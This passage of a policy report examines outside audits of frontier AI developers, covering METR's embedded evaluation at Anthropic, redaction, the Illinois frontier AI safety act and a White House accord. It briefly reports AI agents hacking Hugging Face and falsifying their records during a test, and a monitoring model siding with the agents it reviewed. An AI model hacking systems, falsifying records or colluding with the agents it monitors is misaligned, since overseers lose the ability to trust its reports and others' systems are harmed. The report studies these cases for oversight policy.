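Gyges rejects the comparison with banking because a regulator has authority over a bank, whereas Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. Amodei (2026) later proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should provide for embedded evaluators. Such a law would meet Gyges's objection if it gave the evaluators a right to stay.

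Anthropic also keeps the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Amodei's safeguard is that the company cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a first proposal with any right to redact has already failed on safety. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

The safeguard gives an evaluator clear grounds to object, but a finding can be both unfavourable and proprietary. If Anthropic's AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, that figure would worry the public and interest competitors. Anthropic could redact it to keep it from competitors, and outsiders could not tell whether avoiding public concern had also been a motive.

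METR's assessment in November 2026 came close to this case. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

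So a finding that Anthropic might not have welcomed reached the public. But METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Redacting it matters more than redacting clear-cut evidence would, because another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material, and readers can't judge how likely that is.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator could get the full one. A regulator with both versions could check whether the company had removed anything merely because it was embarrassing.

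### People, money, secrecy and time

Chiodo wants an audit team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. METR's six employees are far too few for that. His standard may be too strict, since an accountant can audit a factory without being able to run it. But the accountant must know enough to recognise an implausible explanation, and few people outside the developers know that much about training frontier models. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

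More money could help train such people. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

The investment also creates a conflict of interest. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, and it is now building a new line of work with a company it will evaluate. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

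Deep audits would also put companies that agreed to them at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

One proposal for protecting trade secrets is to let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could summarise anything too sensitive for even those members to read. The summaries would need careful checking. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view when it read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and a developer's model might similarly favour the developer.

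New models also arrive too quickly for a deep audit of each. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past assessments, six of which date from between 31 January and 16 April 2025. That is about one every two weeks, whereas a level 2 audit takes months. Deep audits therefore have to focus on what outlasts a single model, such as how the company tests its models and who can delay a release. Each new model would still need its own quicker tests.

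### What internal audit could do

A company's own employees can do some of this work. Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks other departments' work and reports to the board of directors. At an AI company, internal auditors could read confidential records without a new contract and would be there all year.

Embedded evaluators could have people grade a random sample of conversations or agent runs every week, and could send a fake security alert to see whether on-call staff pass it on. They could also compare the live service's settings with those in the safety documents, which might reveal the exempt customers in a day. The hospital studies suggest this would be worthwhile, since internal and external reviewers who followed the same procedure agreed reasonably well.

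But the board could keep the results to itself. Internal auditors also depend on the company for their careers, and they may share their colleagues' assumptions about what is safe. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting companies certify their own work when commercial pressure is strong.

Internal auditors could do the routine checks, and an outsider could repeat some of them without warning, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. This would be cheaper than a full outside audit, but the outsider would have to choose which checks to repeat and be free to publish the results.

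She would still have a lot of work to do. Suppose the internal auditors mark 10,000 of the pharmacy chatbot's replies and find 20 failures. If she rechecks 300 of the replies they passed and finds no failures, they could still have missed about 100. To bring that number below 10, she would have to recheck about 3,000 replies, which is less than a third of the work of marking all 10,000 herself.

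## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits: Illinois and the White House accord

METR and the other outsiders who have examined frontier developers did so with the companies' consent. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Twelve weeks later, six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors, but no federal law obliges them to keep the promise.

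### Whom the Illinois Act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones need an audit.

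The pharmacy chain trains no models, so the Act does not cover it. If its chatbot runs on a frontier model, the Act covers the company that made the model, but mainly for *catastrophic risk*. This is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
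- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Bad advice about paracetamol could put a thousand customers in hospital, one at a time, without meeting this definition.

### Reports within 72 hours

Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

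- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

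A near miss therefore counts only if it involves deception. That probably leaves out many incidents, since 82% of those reported in the hospital study had done no harm.

The developer must report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

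The attack on Hugging Face would have been a borderline case. Nobody has reported any injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it counted as deception. The agents falsified parts of their records during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The 72-hour deadline would hardly have mattered, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. A deadline can speed up a company that knows about an incident and is slow to report it, but it doesn't help when staff see a warning and misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

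The reports can also be very short. A developer has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but doesn't have to explain the cause.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials are required to review only the developers' reports. No one can obtain any of the reports through freedom-of-information requests. From 2029 the agency will produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. If it gives only a few totals, it will do little to help other developers, just as a count of near-crashes would have done little to help TWA's pilots at Dulles.

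### What the auditor has to conclude

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes how it handles ten subjects, including the abilities it considers dangerous, its safeguards, the security of its models' weights, its response to incidents and the risks from using models internally. The yearly audits start on the same date or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer, whichever is later.

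The auditor must conclude whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains these duties. She must also describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry them out. In her report, she must explain her methods, the kind of information she reviewed and any conflicts of interest on her team. The lead auditor must sign the report.

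The Act keeps the incident reports as well.

| | Incident report | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| When it starts | Apparently 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect | 1 January 2028 |
| What sets it off | The developer comes to believe that an incident has occurred | The calendar |
| Who writes it | The developer | The auditor |
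| What the public sees | Anonymised information, once a year from 2029 | A summary and a redacted report |

The audit clause covers only its own section, and the duty to report incidents is in another. An auditor could therefore find a company compliant without checking whether it had reported its incidents on time. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company must follow it, so the auditor could examine how staff had handled early warnings, which was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

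Another clause suggests that legislators expected audits to cover incident reporting too. It lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the Illinois one if the federal law requires equivalent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. But the Illinois audit clause doesn't mention the reporting duty, so someone will probably have to decide what "equivalent" means.

### Passing the audit with no outputs sampled

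Suppose a developer's framework requires it to ask each new model 1,000 questions about biological weapons, and to withhold the model if more than ten of the answers are dangerous. The latest model gives four dangerous answers. A committee reviews the result and approves the release. The following year, the auditor reads the test records and the committee's minutes, interviews its members, and finds that the developer followed its framework.

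She is right that the company complied. But she has not asked the model anything herself, and nobody outside the company has looked at the model's answers to customers.

| Question | Audit of compliance | Random sample of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run the test it promised? | Yes, this is its main purpose | No |
| Did the right people see the result before release? | Yes | No |
| How often does the model give dangerous answers in use? | No | Yes, unless they are very rare |
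| How often does it give wrong medical advice? | No | Yes |

The audit is useful because it could catch a company that had quietly dropped a test or ignored the result, neither of which would show up in a sample of outputs. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The auditor may do more than the minimum. The Act gives her access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, and she could argue that she can't assess a safeguard without testing it. But the company could reply that she needs only the records to judge compliance, and a cheaper auditor might never ask to run tests. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, describes AI audits as verifying the "actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". That would be a good audit, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to run a model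 or read its outputs.

The framework could still provide for outside testing, since it must describe how the company uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards. If a company promised thorough outside tests, the auditor would check that they had taken place, but would have much less to check if the company promised only to consult outsiders where appropriate.

The penalties make vague promises more attractive. Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and a company is much more likely to break a specific promise, such as "we hold the model back after more than ten dangerous answers", than a vague one, such as "we conduct appropriate testing". The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

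### Choosing, paying and redacting

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on what the auditor finds. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but as in Gujarat, an auditor who writes a harsh report could still lose next year's contract. The Act does not require random assignment, rotation, repeat checks by a second auditor, or accreditation. The auditor need only be competent and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety.

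It also leaves "financial interest" undefined. Shares in the developer would presumably count. It is less clear whether Accenture's planned investment alongside Anthropic or free use of a developer's models would.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and stop her from copying them or taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

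The agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy, and the developer can redact the report even when they ask for access to it. So they may never see the full version, which Brundage and colleagues suggested giving to regulators in some cases. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a later investigation might be able to obtain it.

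The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, so a developer with something to hide might prefer the fine, as some New York employers evidently did.

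It would find hiding harder than they did, though. From 2027 large developers must register with the agency every year, and the agency will publish a list of those registered. Anyone can then compare the list with the published audits and see who is missing. So few companies are this large that a missing registration would also stand out.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

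1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

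On paper, the third layer is more ambitious than the Illinois audit. A company can follow its own framework perfectly and still have ineffective controls, so an auditor has to test the controls to know whether they work.

The board committee could also help when executives dismiss internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If auditors and safety staff report directly to the board, executives cannot stop a warning from reaching it.

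But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, the government might eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the White House agreed on some. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is softer, as the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external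 auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards she will audit against. That may be useful, because she could criticise weak standards while the company is still drafting them, but she would then be auditing rules she had helped write.

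### An auditor's complaint about the accord

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that assesses other companies' cybersecurity and AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. A developer might hire a firm to check controls that the firm itself designed, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

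Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain business if governments or customers insisted on accredited assessors. The article discloses this. The complaint is still reasonable, since independence is the only qualification for the outsider in Mascellino's account of the accord. Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties to a client before they start, explain their methods and have someone else review the quality of their work, and those rules would bind Schellman too.

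Illinois meets some of the objections, as the table shows.

| | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every large frontier developer | The six signatories |
| What the auditor assesses | Whether the company has complied | Whether its controls are working |
| Who may be the auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | An "independent" auditor or evaluator |
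| Who receives the findings | The public and two state offices, after redaction | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for not having an audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

The federal government is adding incident reporting separately. In October 2026, the task force that oversees the accord told AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the system may depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, as the audits do.

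### Reporting without an audit

California and New York regulated frontier developers before Illinois did. Their laws also require companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit.

California's law, SB 53, is the model for the other two. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind it. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, and gives government bodies the means to check that evidence.

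The "verify" half is less developed. The Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have since taken other jobs, including one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California Office of Emergency Services, which is another sign of how small the field is.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines incident reporting with outside evaluation of models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because qualified evaluators are scarce.

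| | Time allowed for reporting an incident | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's Act | 72 hours | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None set | Assessment of whether controls work |

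Other laws require outside examination of particular uses of AI, as New York City's does for hiring. According to Cooley, Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. A similar law could cover the pharmacy's chatbot if the government classed advice about medicines as high-risk, whereas laws based on the size of a model's training run do not apply to the pharmacy.

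### Whether to require audits by law

Pritzker, quoted in the Daily Herald in support of the Illinois law, said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Illinois Senate Democrats that it put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Preventing catastrophes is also the best argument for auditing over incident reporting, because a system that waits for incidents is poorly suited to stopping an event that must not happen even once.

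Under the Illinois mandate, a developer can still drop its auditor, but it must then hire another, whereas a developer that fell out with METR could go without an audit. The mandate also means that careful developers no longer pay for audits while their rivals avoid the expense.

Illinois requires the audit only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the cost of the audit itself is a weak objection there. The objection would be stronger if a law required the same audit of small developers, and Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for them.

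Companies also complain that they must follow a different law in each state. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork" and note that the Trump administration strongly opposed them. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share a core template, and Illinois has barred its cities from adding rules for frontier models. The audit is the main requirement a developer would face only in Illinois, and a single audit could serve other states that later adopted the requirement.

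A more serious objection is that the field may not be ready. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but such standards hardly exist for frontier AI. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights nonprofit, accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it adds that tests that measure what assessors want them to are notoriously difficult to build, and that how people will use a system is hard to predict. Experts also disagree on which risks matter most. If a law fixed a test too early, auditors might go on using it long after it had stopped being suitable for newer models.

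Illinois avoids this by leaving the tests to the companies and the methods to the auditors, which is also why the audit may reveal little about how models behave. Waiting has a drawback too, because models could become much more capable before the first audits, which come eighteen months after the Act's signing. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 32-fold in that period.

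### How an audit can protect the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important ways AI does harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

The clearest way for that to happen is a liability shield, which gives a company that passes an outside assessment some protection against later lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let developers use certification by a private body as a defence against certain injury claims.

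The advantage is that companies would volunteer for assessment without the state forcing them. But they would be rewarded simply for getting the certificate. Suppose certification saves a developer $5 million a year in expected legal costs, and every certifier charges $1 million. A strict certifier requires $6 million of extra safety work, while a lenient one requires none. The developer loses $2 million by choosing the strict certifier and gains $4 million by choosing the lenient one. If it chooses the lenient one, its customers are no safer, and people it injures will find it harder to win compensation.

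A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning certifiers at random, or by withdrawing the protection when a certifier missed something obvious. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by those on it. That would help more with dishonest auditors than with lenient ones.

The Illinois Act does not limit anyone's rights under existing law, so a clean audit would not by itself defeat a claim from someone a model had harmed. The Act also does not give that person a new right to sue. A developer could still show the audit to a jury as evidence that it had been careful. The jury would need to understand that the auditor had checked whether the company followed its own procedures and might never have tested the model.
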